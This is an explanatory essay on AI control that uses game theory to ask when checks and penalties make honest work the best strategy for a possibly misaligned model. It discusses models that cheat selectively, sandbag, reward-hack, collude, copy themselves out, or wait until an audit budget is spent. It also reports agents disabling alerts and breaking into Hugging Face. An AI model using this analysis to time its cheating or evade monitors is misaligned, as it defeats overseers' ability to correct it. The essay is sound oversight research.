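# AI control and incentives: can oversight make honest work the best strategy for a model that may be misaligned?

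## What does it mean for honest work to be a model's best strategy?

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can use an AI model safely without assuming that it shares their aims. Its basic tool is the control protocol, a set of rules for using and checking a model that should work even if the model tries to undermine the people who run it. Suppose a software company has a language model write most of its code, far more than its engineers can read. The engineers review some of the files, run automatic tests on the rest, and ship the product. If the model left a hidden weakness in a file that nobody reviewed, or did a worse job than it could have, the company might not find out for months, or at all.

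The company wants honest work, which means doing the assigned task as well as possible, without secretly causing harm or deliberately slacking. It could look for a model that cares about the task, which is the goal of alignment research. It could also arrange checks, penalties and rewards so that honest work is the best strategy even for a model that cares about something else.

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation a player may face, including those where no one is watching. Honest work is a model's best strategy if no other strategy would better achieve the model's aims, given how its overseers behave. Honest work may be the best strategy for a model at a company that reviews half its code, but a poor one for the same model at a company that reviews only 1%. If the overseers' strategy is also their best response to the model's, then no party can gain by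 changing its strategy alone, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

A model "aims" at an outcome, in the sense used here, if its choices across many situations are the ones that would bring that outcome about. This need not imply that the model has feelings or consciousness. Saying that a model has an aim is a prediction about how it will behave, which can be wrong.

### Why a clean record settles little

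A misaligned model has different aims from the people who deploy it. A reward-maximising model aims at whatever its training or scoring process rewards. If the graders reward code that passes the tests, it aims to pass the tests, and it writes good code when that is the easiest way to pass. Strictly speaking, it is also misaligned, because a high score is not the same as a finished task. It has its own name because the overseers assign the scores and can use them to influence its behaviour, which they may not be able to do with a model whose aim is further removed from the scores.

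Reward hacking is a familiar problem in which a model completes tasks in unintended and often risky ways to get a higher reward (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, thinks current training encourages this. According to his host's summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes lead them to cheat more cleverly.

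Now suppose the engineers have reviewed 500 files and found nothing wrong. A model that cares about the task might leave that record with probability 0.98, and a misaligned model that expected the reviews and was waiting for a better opportunity might leave it with probability 0.97. Under Bayes' rule, the record shifts the odds between these two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities, about 1.01, so engineers who started at even odds would stay very close to them. These numbers are invented, but most other choices would lead to the same conclusion. Although the record rules out a model that misbehaves carelessly, it gives the engineers almost no evidence about whether the model would misbehave selectively.

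The argument requires the model to have some idea of when people are checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that models can now often detect tests, which makes test results less trustworthy. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what an evaluator is looking for) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaved better when it thought it was being tested would show the reverse. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful at least for ranking models.

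A model's record of good behaviour is less useful for predicting a rare lapse that the model chooses carefully. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. It adds that safeguards which block actions also limit what anyone can learn about how a model would act without them. For example, if a coding model never opened the payroll database because it had no access, that isn't evidence of what it would do with access.

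### Three reasons for good conduct

Say the company's model has never copied customer data to an outside server. The model may be aligned in this respect, meaning that it wants to do its task and has no interest in copying the data. The company may have deterred it, meaning that the model is open to copying the data but expects the engineers to catch it, and expects to lose more by that than it could gain. Or the model may be unable to copy the data out because the machine it runs on has no outside connection.

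Control protocols work through deterrence and inability, which people often confuse, partly because the same equipment can serve both. A monitor that holds a suspicious action until an engineer approves it makes the harm impossible in that instance, provided that it recognises the action. A monitor that reports the action an hour later can't stop it, and affects the model's behaviour only if the model expects the report and stands to lose by it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the safeguard would still work if the model didn't know about it, as a locked door would and a camera meant to deter would not.

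Inability and deterrence also rest on different assumptions. A company that relies on inability must judge correctly what the model can do, which is harder when the model is very capable, but it doesn't need to assume anything about the model's aims. A company that relies on deterrence must assume that the model has something to lose, believes the check is real, and takes the risk of being caught into account when it acts. If the model has nothing to lose, deterrence fails however good the checks are.

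Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent, a model that acts through software tools, disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. If that is the whole story, the agent made an honest mistake, and the threat of a penalty would have made little difference because it wasn't cheating. A permission setting that blocked its access to the alerts would have worked.

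### The main arrangements

The worker is the model that does the task, and the checker is the person or model that examines its output. A model is trusted if its overseers judge it unlikely to work against them, and untrusted if it might. Trusted models are usually weaker than untrusted ones. Casper and Mindermann list several open research problems, including how humans and relatively trusted, weaker systems can together monitor untrusted, smarter ones.

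In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reads the untrusted model's work and passes anything suspicious to a human. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor might itself be misaligned and is often another copy of the untrusted model, so the overseers also need some reason to believe its reports. In editing, a trusted model rewrites suspicious work instead of only flagging it. In resampling, the overseers have the untrusted model attempt the same step again and use the further attempts to decide what to accept. In a red-team/blue-team evaluation, one group designs the safeguards and another tries to defeat them as a misaligned model would, so that the designers can find weaknesses before a real model exploits them.

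All of these require someone to establish that the checker can be trusted. Casper and Mindermann note that the alignment of AI overseers is unverified, and that the problem grows as developers hand more of their internal safety oversight to AI systems. Models may also collude, meaning that workers or checkers act jointly in a way that defeats a check, whether or not they communicate.

### Detection, gain and loss

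Whether a dishonest model does better by cheating than by working honestly depends on three quantities. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the overseers catch a given piece of dishonest work. The gain, g, is how much more the model gets from undetected cheating than from honest work. The loss, L, is what it forfeits, relative to honest work, if the overseers catch it.

p is the rate of checking multiplied by the chance that a check exposes a hidden fault. If the engineers review one file in five, and a review exposes nine hidden faults in ten, then p is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Doubling the number of reviews doubles p only if the reviewers stay as careful. Deterrence depends on the model's own estimate of p. An overseer can try to set that estimate through commitment, a binding and believed announcement of how often it will check.

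The model's own aims determine g and L. Retraining may seem like a severe penalty to the engineers, but it adds nothing to L if the model's aims give it no reason to avoid retraining. Both quantities are also measured against what the model gets for honest work. Suppose the company gives a bonus, in whatever the model values, for all work that passes inspection. A model that cheats without being caught gets the same bonus as an honest one, so the bonus leaves g unchanged and raises L, because a model that is caught loses it. A bounty instead rewards a worker or checker whose correct answer exposes another's cheating. False alarms, in which the checker flags honest work as dishonest, lower L, because a model that is often penalized for honest work has less to lose by cheating.

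### Harm and slacking

Dishonest work can be a harmful act or deliberate slacking, and p is rarely the same for both. A harmful act adds something that should not be there, such as a hidden weakness in the code or a copy of private data on the wrong machine. A model that slacks withholds effort, for example by returning a mediocre program when it could have written a good one, or by reporting that it found no bugs after hardly looking. This is usually called sandbagging, a term Casper and Mindermann apply to a model that understates its harmful capabilities when it can tell that it is being tested.

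A reviewer who is very good at finding hidden weaknesses may still pass a slow, clumsy program, because clumsy programs are normal and nothing in the file shows that this one is deliberate. To catch slacking, the reviewer needs some idea of how well the model could have done, which the engineers may not have when the model is better than they are. A performance check can miss a hidden weakness, because a program can beat every speed target and still contain one. So under the same protocol, the probability of detection, p, might be 0.9 for one kind of dishonesty and 0.05 for the other.

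The company can cut a model off from the network, but restricting its access won't stop it from slacking. If the model doesn't care about the task, the company has to give it an incentive to try.

### Where developers place monitoring

Developers commonly combine several safeguards. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described this approach as defence in depth, in which every safeguard has flaws but one may stop what another lets through. The benefit depends on the safeguards failing in different cases.

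OpenAI's statements from the second half of 2026 show how one leading company arranges its safeguards. In August it paused some training after agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named monitoring, alignment and security as the safeguards to strengthen. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what a system can reach, and monitoring helps people detect and respond to trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general statement of 18 November 2026, lists four layers: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The three reasons for good conduct correspond to these safeguards roughly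 as follows.

| Layer | How it produces good conduct | Effect on deliberate slacking |
|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | The model wants to do the task | Removes the motive, if it succeeds |
| Sandboxing | The model is unable to reach what it could harm | None |
| Blocking safeguards | The model is unable to complete an act that the safeguard recognises | None |
| Monitoring | Deterrence, or inability if someone steps in soon enough | Some, if the monitor can judge effort |

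Deterrence has no layer of its own and arises, if at all, as a side effect of monitoring. How far monitoring works by deterrence rather than prevention depends on its speed. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, and if it can act before the alert, monitoring can only deter it or help people repair the damage. By November, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company could halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. That makes monitoring somewhat more able to prevent harm, though a person or an automated system must first give the order.

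How much a company relies on each layer also changes over a model's life. During research, OpenAI puts containment first, though ITHome reported that the company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone cannot hold highly capable models. Once employees use a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. The software company with its unread code is in the same position. A model needs access to be useful, but each new permission removes some of the protection that came from what the model was unable to do.

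Outside evaluators have started to examine some of these layers. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misconduct. TheZvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims Apollo will assess: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first claim concerns the goals the model has acquired and the last is close to p, but none concerns what a model would lose if it were caught.

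On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under such a rule, a quantity close to p would help determine which models a company may build. But a high p does not by itself make honest work the best strategy, because a model with enough to gain, or little enough to lose, could still do better by cheating.

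## How much checking makes cheating a losing choice?

Cheating gains a model g if the overseers miss it and costs the model L if they catch it, which happens with probability p. On average, compared with honest work, it changes the model's position by (1 − p)g − pL. Honest work is at least as good if that average is zero or less, which means that

pL ≥ (1 − p)g.

Moving the terms in p to the left gives p(g + L) ≥ g, and therefore

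p ≥ g/(g + L).

The fraction on the right is the detection probability at which the model does equally well whether it cheats or works honestly. To deter cheating, the overseers should aim a little above it.

Suppose the model would gain 1 unit of whatever it values if it slipped a fault into a file unnoticed, and lose 4 if the engineers noticed. Then p must be at least 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, to remove the incentive to cheat. The software company's p of 0.18 is just short of that. To reach 0.2, its engineers would have to review two files in nine instead of one in five.

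Suppose one fault would later let the model copy itself to a server outside the company, and that the model values this at 99 but would lose only 1 from the penalty. The threshold rises to 99/100. The engineers can't reach that even by reading every file, because their reviews miss one fault in ten, which limits p to 0.9. They would need a penalty of 11 at p = 0.9, or 451 at their present p of 0.18.

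| Gain as a multiple of the loss (g/L) | Lowest p that deters | Share of cheating the overseers can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Once the gain from cheating (g) is much larger than the loss from being caught (L), each tenfold increase in g means that overseers can miss only about a tenth as much cheating if it is to remain a losing choice. Raising L along with g would help, but this often isn't possible, because the worst thing the company can do to a model is probably much the same whether the model wrote a sloppy function or planted code to help it escape the company's servers.

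Such acts are also rare, which gives the engineers fewer chances to catch the model. If cheating on a file has an 18% chance of being caught, a model that cheats on twenty files has only about a 2% chance of getting away with all of them, so the engineers will almost certainly learn that something is wrong. But a model that cheats once, on the one act it cares about, has an 82% chance of escaping, and the engineers may never get a warning.

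The condition has to hold for each opportunity to cheat separately. A company might have an average p of 0.9 across its codebase, but if the model can tell that the build scripts are rarely checked and p there is only 0.05, the condition fails for the build scripts.

### Catching more or punishing more

Economists have reasoned about crime in this way for decades. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Utility is a number that stands for how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

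pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, including any satisfaction in it, and f is the punishment in money terms. If V is the utility of the honest alternative, then g is U(Y) − V and L is V − U(Y − f), and the offence fails to pay exactly when pL ≥ (1 − p)g.

On this account, criminals may have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose from crime. That is part of its appeal for AI control, which tries to avoid relying on a model's motives. But the overseers still have to know what the model stands to gain or lose, which is hard when they are unsure of its aims.

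For someone who cares only about average income, the condition simplifies to pf ≥ g, where f = g + L is how much worse off an offender is if caught than if not. A fine of 10,000 that one offender in a hundred pays deters as well as a fine of 1,000 that one in ten pays, and the larger fine needs far fewer police. Becker concluded that if offenders were neutral or averse to risk, society would lose least by making p tiny and f enormous.

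For an AI company, that would mean checking almost nothing and threatening a severe punishment. Becker had reservations, however, citing estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the size of the punishment. In his theory, this pattern implies that offenders like risk, because people who like risk respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Whether this applies to a language model is an open question, because nobody has a settled account of a model's attitude to risk.

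Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, so raising f can lower p. Similarly, if a company's penalty for suspected sabotage were to scrap a model that was expensive to train, its engineers might demand near-certain proof before they called anything sabotage. The penalty would then do less to deter a model that could predict their reluctance.

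Becker's goal also differed from that of AI control. He wanted to minimise the combined cost of crimes, policing and punishment, and the policy that does this usually leaves some crimes undeterred. Leaving some acts undeterred is reasonable when the result is clumsy code, but less reasonable when one such act could do more damage than all the others together.

### Paying contractors whom nobody trusts

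The closest thing to a worked-out contract for an untrusted worker comes from computer science. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which looks for alien signals in radio data, split a huge computation among strangers' computers, and some of the strangers cheat. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) mentions a modified SETI@home program that did no computation and sent back made-up results, although the only prize was a place on a leaderboard.

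Their model has a boss and a contractor. The boss pays a reward r for a job and charges a fine f if it finds the answer is wrong. For many jobs the only way to check an answer is to do the job again, so the boss checks only some answers. The contractor can do the work properly or take a shortcut, which takes less work but is sometimes wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the job is to check whether electronic coins are genuine. Most are, so a contractor who always answers "genuine" without looking will usually be right.

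The boss can only fine a shortcut when it gives a wrong answer and the boss checks that answer. So p is the share of wrong answers that the boss checks, multiplied by the chance that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. A contractor taking the shortcut earns (1 − p)r − pf on average, minus whatever the shortcut costs. The boss has no idea what that cost is, so Belenkiy and colleagues take the worst case, in which the shortcut is free. It then earns nothing if

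f/r ≥ (1 − p)/p.

This is the deterrence condition with r in place of g and f in place of L, because cheating is now compared with turning the job down, which pays zero, instead of with honest work. If the fine is high enough, a rational contractor will either do the job accurately enough or refuse it. To avoid refusals, the boss must set r above the cost of honest work.

Suppose the boss checks 10% of the answers and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. Then p is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the fine must be at least 99 times the reward. The boss hires only contractors who can afford the fine, so a contractor earning a dollar per job would need at least 99 dollars in its account to get any work. At this ratio, no shortcut that is right less than 90% of the time will pay, but a more accurate one still might. To rule out a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the fine would have to be 999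 times the reward.

Most of the difficulty comes from lucky guesses, which the paper gets rid of by having the boss ask for a record of every intermediate step as well as the answer. To keep this short, the contractor runs the record through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string that is practically impossible to produce without the data. When the boss checks a job, it redoes the work, computes the string and compares it with the contractor's. A contractor who guessed "genuine" may have the right answer but has no record from which to compute the string.

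Almost every shortcut now fails a check, so p rises from 0.01 to nearly 0.1, the share of answers that the boss checks. Belenkiy and colleagues prove that a ratio of 1 divided by that share, which is 10 here, is enough. (The earlier formula gives 9 for p = 0.1, so their ratio is slightly higher than needed.) The boss still checks only 10% of the answers, whereas it would have had to check about 91% to bring the ratio down to 10 by checking alone.

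The proof assumes that any shortcut using only a fraction of the proper computation produces the correct intermediate steps at most about that fraction of the time. For example, a contractor that does 30% of the work on average can get the steps right about 30% of the time by doing three jobs in ten properly and guessing the rest. The assumption is plausible for a fixed program. To compare results, the boss also needs the program to always give the same output for the same input, so the boss has to supply any random numbers the program uses.

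This is much harder to apply to a language model writing code. There is no single correct series of steps for writing a payroll system, and two honest attempts may share almost no lines. The company could record the model's computation and replay it with the same random numbers, which would confirm that the output came from that model. But if the model was deliberately slacking, the replay would reproduce the same poor work. The contractor in the paper cheats by running a different program from the one the boss prescribed, but when a model sandbags, the fault is in the prescribed program itself.

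Some contractors want to do damage and don't care about the pay. For them, the fine only limits how many wrong answers they can afford. At the minimum ratio, such a contractor could send a wrong answer every time and still break even, because its rewards for unchecked answers would cover its fines. If the boss raises the fine until pf is five times the reward, which means a fine of 50 times the reward when p is 0.1, the contractor can afford to be wrong only about 20% of the time and must do honest work the rest of the time to cover its fines. This limits a contractor that wants to spoil as many results as possible, but it does little to stop one that has saved enough to cover the fine for the one wrong answer it cares about.

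### The overseer's temptation to stop checking

The contract above takes the rate of checking as given. In practice checks cost money, and an overseer who keeps finding nothing will start to doubt that they are worthwhile. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which grew out of work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). Game theorists have since applied these games to many other activities in which inspection is mandatory.

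The simplest version has one overseer, one worker and one piece of work. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. The table below uses invented numbers, with the overseer's payoff first in each cell and the worker's second. As before, the worker's g is 1 and L is 4. A check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, undetected cheating lowers it by 10, and fixing cheating that a check catches lowers it by a further 1. Checks always work here, so p is the rate of checking. Checkers that make mistakes need separate treatment.

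| | Worker is honest | Worker cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −1, 0 | −2, −4 |
| Overseer doesn't check | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the worker is sure to be honest, the overseer saves money by not checking. If the overseer isn't checking, the worker gains by cheating. Once the worker cheats, the overseer does better to check, and the worker then does better to be honest again.

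In the only equilibrium, both act at random. The overseer checks with probability 0.2, the threshold from the deterrence condition, which leaves the worker indifferent between honesty and cheating. The worker still cheats on one job in nine, which leaves the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking, because it loses an average of 10 × 1/9 per job if it skips the check and 1 + 1/9 if it checks, both about 1.11.

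A heavier penalty doesn't reduce this cheating. If L doubles to 8, the overseer can cut its checks to one job in nine, but the worker still cheats on one job in nine, because the cheating rate depends on the overseer's costs, which don't include L. Lowering the cost of checks does reduce cheating. If a check costs half as much, the worker cheats on one job in eighteen.

The overseer does better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will check 21% of jobs, and the worker believes it. Cheating then loses on average, so the worker is always honest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) calls this inspector leadership and credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. The overseer can even announce exactly 20%. The worker then does equally well by cheating or being honest, but in equilibrium it is honest, because otherwise the overseer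 could raise the rate slightly and make it so. The overseer's loss falls from 1.11 per job to 0.2, all of which comes from the checks themselves. The worker gets zero with or without the commitment, so the commitment doesn't hurt it.

The overseer has to keep paying for checks that it expects will find nothing, because the worker is honest only while the checks continue. Skipping them on any given day would save money, and a company under pressure might well question the expense. Von Stengel suggests committing to the checks by using a roulette wheel or other random device to determine when to inspect, with a probability the other side can verify. The software company could let a program choose the files for review and give no engineer the authority to skip one before a deadline.

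### Few inspections and many opportunities

An overseer often has a fixed number of checks to use over a long period. An arms inspector may be allowed a few visits a year, and a company may have money for a few thorough audits before a release. Von Stengel analyses a game with n periods and m inspections, in which the inspected party can break the rules at most once per period and can count the inspector's visits. The inspector catches a violation if it happens in an inspected period, and the game then ends. Otherwise the violation succeeds and the inspector doesn't find out.

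The solution gives the probability with which the inspector should inspect in the current period. Let b be the penalty for a detected violation as a multiple of the reward for a successful one, which corresponds to L/g. Define s(n, m) as the sum, for i from 0 to m, of the number of ways of choosing i periods out of n, multiplied by b to the power m − i. As long as there are more periods than inspections left, the inspector should inspect with probability

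s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m).

With a single inspection left, this comes to 1/(n + b). Suppose a company has ten files to accept and can do only one audit, and the model's g is 1 and its L is 4. The company audits the first file with probability 1/14. If it hasn't used the audit, it audits the second with probability 1/13, and so on. If it reaches the last file with the audit unused, it audits that file for certain. At the start, each of the first nine files has a 1 in 14 chance of being audited, and the last has a 5 in 14 chance.

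If the company commits to this schedule, the model stays honest for as long as the audit is unused, even though the first file has an audit probability of only 0.07 and a model with these payoffs would otherwise need a p of 0.2 to deter it. The lower probability is enough because the model can wait. If it is honest on the first file and the audit falls there, it can then cheat later with no risk, which is worth 1. Cheating would have lost it 4 in that case, so it stands to lose 5. If the audit doesn't fall on the first file, an honest model still has a chance to cheat later that is worth 8/13, so it gains only 5/13 by cheating now. With a g of 5/13 and an L of 5, the deterrence condition gives a threshold of exactly 1/14, or about 0.07.

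So the model is honest because it expects a better chance to cheat later, and it cheats once the audit has been used. In von Stengel's theorem for a committed inspector, the inspected party acts legally while any inspections remain, then commits a violation in every remaining period, up to the number it intended. If the model wants to cheat only once, it succeeds with probability 9/14, or about 64%. If it will cheat whenever it safely can, the company ends up with an average of 3.2 bad files out of ten. In both cases, every audit comes back clean. An inspector who can't commit does worse, because the inspected party also sometimes cheats, at random, while inspections remain.

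If the company doubled its budget to two audits, a model that wants to cheat once would still succeed about 36% of the time, according to von Stengel's formulas. The company could instead audit each file independently with a probability just over 0.2. This also averages about two audits in ten files, but it deters the model on every file because auditing one file doesn't make auditing the next less likely. The number of audits would vary, however, so the company must be ready to carry out four or five sometimes. Von Stengel mentions an overall frequency of this kind, with a public random device, as a possible extension of his model.

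Hiding the audits would also work, because the model couldn't tell when they had run out. A model with no memory of earlier tasks may be unable to count audits anyway, though it could learn a lot about them from review comments in the files or a message that the audit team has gone home.

More encouragingly, the paper also finds that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector who doesn't know that number can still use it. This fits the situation of a company that can't know which of its old files contain hidden weaknesses. The result also allows the rewards to differ from one violation to the next, as when someone diverts nuclear material bit by bit and the last theft completes a bomb.

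Von Stengel proves, however, that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. A thief caught taking the last piece has to lose correspondingly more than one caught taking the first. If there is a fixed limit on what the company can take from a model, the condition fails when the stakes are highest. The best schedule then depends on how far the model has already got, which the company can't see.

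### When no contract works

An overseer's means are limited in other ways than the number of its inspections. Khouzani, Pham and Cid, in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, put limits on everything at once. Their employer has a maximum fine F that it can enforce, a maximum reward R that it can afford to pay, and a maximum share of jobs, Λ, that it can audit. It tolerates no wrong answers, so it wants the cheapest contract under which a worker will always be honest. (Their paper is mostly about what happens when two workers do the same job, which is a different problem.)

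A single worker who does the work honestly earns r at a cost of c, for a net of r − c. A worker who makes up an answer avoids that cost and keeps r if there is no audit, but loses r and pays a fine f if there is one. Audits are perfect in this model, and workers must show their intermediate steps, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. Cheating therefore saves the worker c, but getting caught leaves it r + f worse off than going undetected. Honest work is at least as profitable as cheating only if the audit rate multiplied by r + f is at least c, just as Becker's pf must be at least g.

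If it has enough room, the employer does best to set the fine as high as it can and pay the worker exactly its cost. The audit rate it needs is then

c/(c + F).

With a cost of 1 and a maximum fine of 4, the overseer audits one job in five. Raising the maximum fine to 9 reduces that to one in ten. With no fine, the overseer would have to audit every job if it pays no more than the cost.

Khouzani and colleagues reject the simplest scheme, a gigantic fine F with almost no auditing, because the threat isn't credible. The employer couldn't collect such a fine from a worker it caught, and liability law may cap it anyway. Becker's tiny p and enormous f have the same problem. Khouzani and colleagues suggest thinking of F as a deposit that the worker pays in advance. A penalty deters only up to the amount the worker has to lose, and for an AI model it's unclear what that amount even means.

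Suppose the employer can audit only one job in ten, while the maximum fine is still 4. The reward and the fine must now add up to at least 10, so the employer has to offer a reward of 6 for work that costs the worker 1. The surplus of 5 gives the worker a reason to be honest, because the worker loses it if caught cheating. Making up for missing audits this way is expensive. If each audit costs 1, an employer that can audit a fifth of its jobs pays a total of 1.2 per job, while one that can audit only a tenth pays 6.1.

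But the employer may not have 6 to offer. If the most it can pay is 5, then even at the highest reward, the highest fine and the highest audit rate, a worker who cheats loses only 0.1 × (5 + 4), or 0.9, on average, and saves 1. There is no contract that the worker would accept and that would keep it honest. In general this happens when

Λ(R + F) < c,

which Khouzani and colleagues write as F < c/Λ − R. Relaxing any one of the limits far enough would fix it. With an affordable reward of 10, the employer could do without fines altogether and just refuse to pay for bad work. If it can't audit at all, though, no reward or fine will help, since the worker never faces either of them for cheating.

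The paper assumes that workers are lazy and don't want to cause harm, so a worker can gain no more than the effort it avoids, which the employer can estimate. A model with other goals may gain far more from a single act, and its overseers may have no idea how much. They can still calculate the largest gain that their checks would deter, which is L multiplied by p/(1 − p). If the engineers who miss one fault in ten review everything, and the model has only 1 unit to lose, that gain is 9 units. If an act might be worth more than that to the model, the engineers have to make sure the model can't do it.

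## What can a model gain or lose?

A contractor pays a fine with money, but a language model has none, so L has to come from somewhere else. If the software company's engineers catch their model cheating, they can give its work a low score, retrain it, replace it, shut it down, or take away its access to tools and data. How much the model loses from each of these depends on its aims.

| Penalty | Model wants a high score on its present task | Model wants high scores for as long as it runs | Model wants a lasting outcome in the world |
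|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reward | A loss | A loss | No loss in itself |
| Retraining | No loss once the score is in | A loss only if it cares about its later versions' scores | A loss if later versions would drop the aim |
| Replacement | No loss once the score is in | A loss of future scores | A loss unless the successor shares the aim |
| Shutdown | No loss once the score is in | A loss of future scores | A loss unless other models pursue the aim |
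| Lost access | A loss only if this task needs it | A loss if future scores suffer | A loss if the access would have helped |

A low score is a direct loss only for a model that aims for high scores, and only while someone is still scoring its work. In training, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Once the model is working for customers, there may be no score, so a company that wanted to penalise a reward-maximising model with low scores would have to keep grading its work.

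Retraining alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it changes the model instead of taking something from it. A contractor who pays a fine is the same person with less money, but a retrained model may want different things. Suppose a model cares only about getting a high score on today's file. It cheats, and the engineers find out tomorrow and retrain it. The retraining may well make later versions more honest, which is a good reason to do it, but the prospect of being retrained gave the model no reason not to cheat.

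A model with a lasting aim, such as getting a certain program onto as many computers as possible, has more to lose. If it expects its later versions to abandon that aim, retraining is a setback. It can avoid the setback by working honestly or by hiding its cheating better. L includes only the part of the setback caused by cheating, so if the company retrains the model every month whatever the engineers find, the threat of retraining adds little to L.

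Whether a misaligned model loses by being replaced depends on whether the next model would further its goals. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, considers whether a model could count on this. It basically can't if its preferences are about itself. If training produces aims more or less at random from a wide range, two misaligned models are also unlikely to share them. Developers can make shared aims even less likely by changing the training data between models, which makes replacement a heavier penalty.

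Losing access is the penalty whose effect depends least on what the model wants, because tools, data and computing power are useful for most aims. But restricting access also hurts the company, since a coding model is of little use if it can't open the code. A model that knew how badly the company needed its work might doubt that the company would carry out the threat.

### The value of keeping the job

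Most employers can't fine their workers heavily either, but they can fire them. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much a job must be worth for that threat to keep people working. In their model, a worker can make an effort, which costs the worker e per unit of time, or shirk and save e. The firm catches shirkers at a rate q and fires them. Let V be the value of having the job and U the value of being unemployed, each counting the worker's whole future. Workers have no reason to shirk if

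q(V − U) ≥ e.

If a fired worker could get an identical job the same day, V would equal U, and no wage would stop anyone shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz used this to explain unemployment. Firms raise wages to make their jobs worth keeping, but at those wages they hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal a deterrent. A pay cut wouldn't work as a punishment, because a worker on lower pay has less to lose and would shirk again.

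Written in terms of the wage, their condition is that a job must pay more than unemployment is worth, per unit of time, by at least

e(1 + (r + b)/q),

where r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future and b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to shirking. Say effort costs 1 a year, r is 0.05 and q is 0.5, so that a shirker lasts two years on average before the firm notices. If jobs otherwise last ten years on average, b is 0.1 and the premium is 1.3. If they last six months, b is 2 and the premium is 5.1. For jobs that last a month it is 25.1. Workers who will soon be leaving anyway have little reason not to cheat.

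The same reasoning applies to a model that gets something it values from each task. Suppose each task brings it 1 unit, and a benefit one task later is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. The 0.9 is its discount factor. Its future tasks are then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9. If the company stops using the model after catching it, the model loses those 9 units. Let G be what it gains by cheating on the present task, and suppose it keeps G even if the engineers find out afterwards. Cheating doesn't pay if

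9p ≥ G.

With p at 0.2, the threat of removal deters cheating for gains of up to 1.8. Even if detection were certain, the model would cheat for a gain above 9 and accept its removal. The same limits apply to a model that plans to cheat on every task until the engineers catch it.

This is the earlier deterrence condition with g = G and L = 9 − G, since a model that keeps its gain loses that much less when the engineers catch it. If they could catch the cheating in time to undo the gain, L would be the full 9. A p of 0.2 would then deter cheating for gains of up to 2.25, and certain detection would deter it for a gain of any size. An audit that finds a stolen file a month after the theft therefore deters less than one that finds it before the model can use it.

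### When the model expects to be replaced

A discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be no next task. A perfectly patient model that expects the company to replace it with probability 0.1 after each task has a discount factor of 0.9. If the probability is 0.5, so is the discount factor, and all the model's future tasks together are worth only as much to it as one task now.

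| Discount factor | Value of future tasks | Largest gain deterred at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 19.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If a model knows that a task is its last, the threat of removal does not deter it from cheating, whatever the probability p of being caught. More checks would affect its choice only if the engineers could catch the cheating in time to undo the gain.
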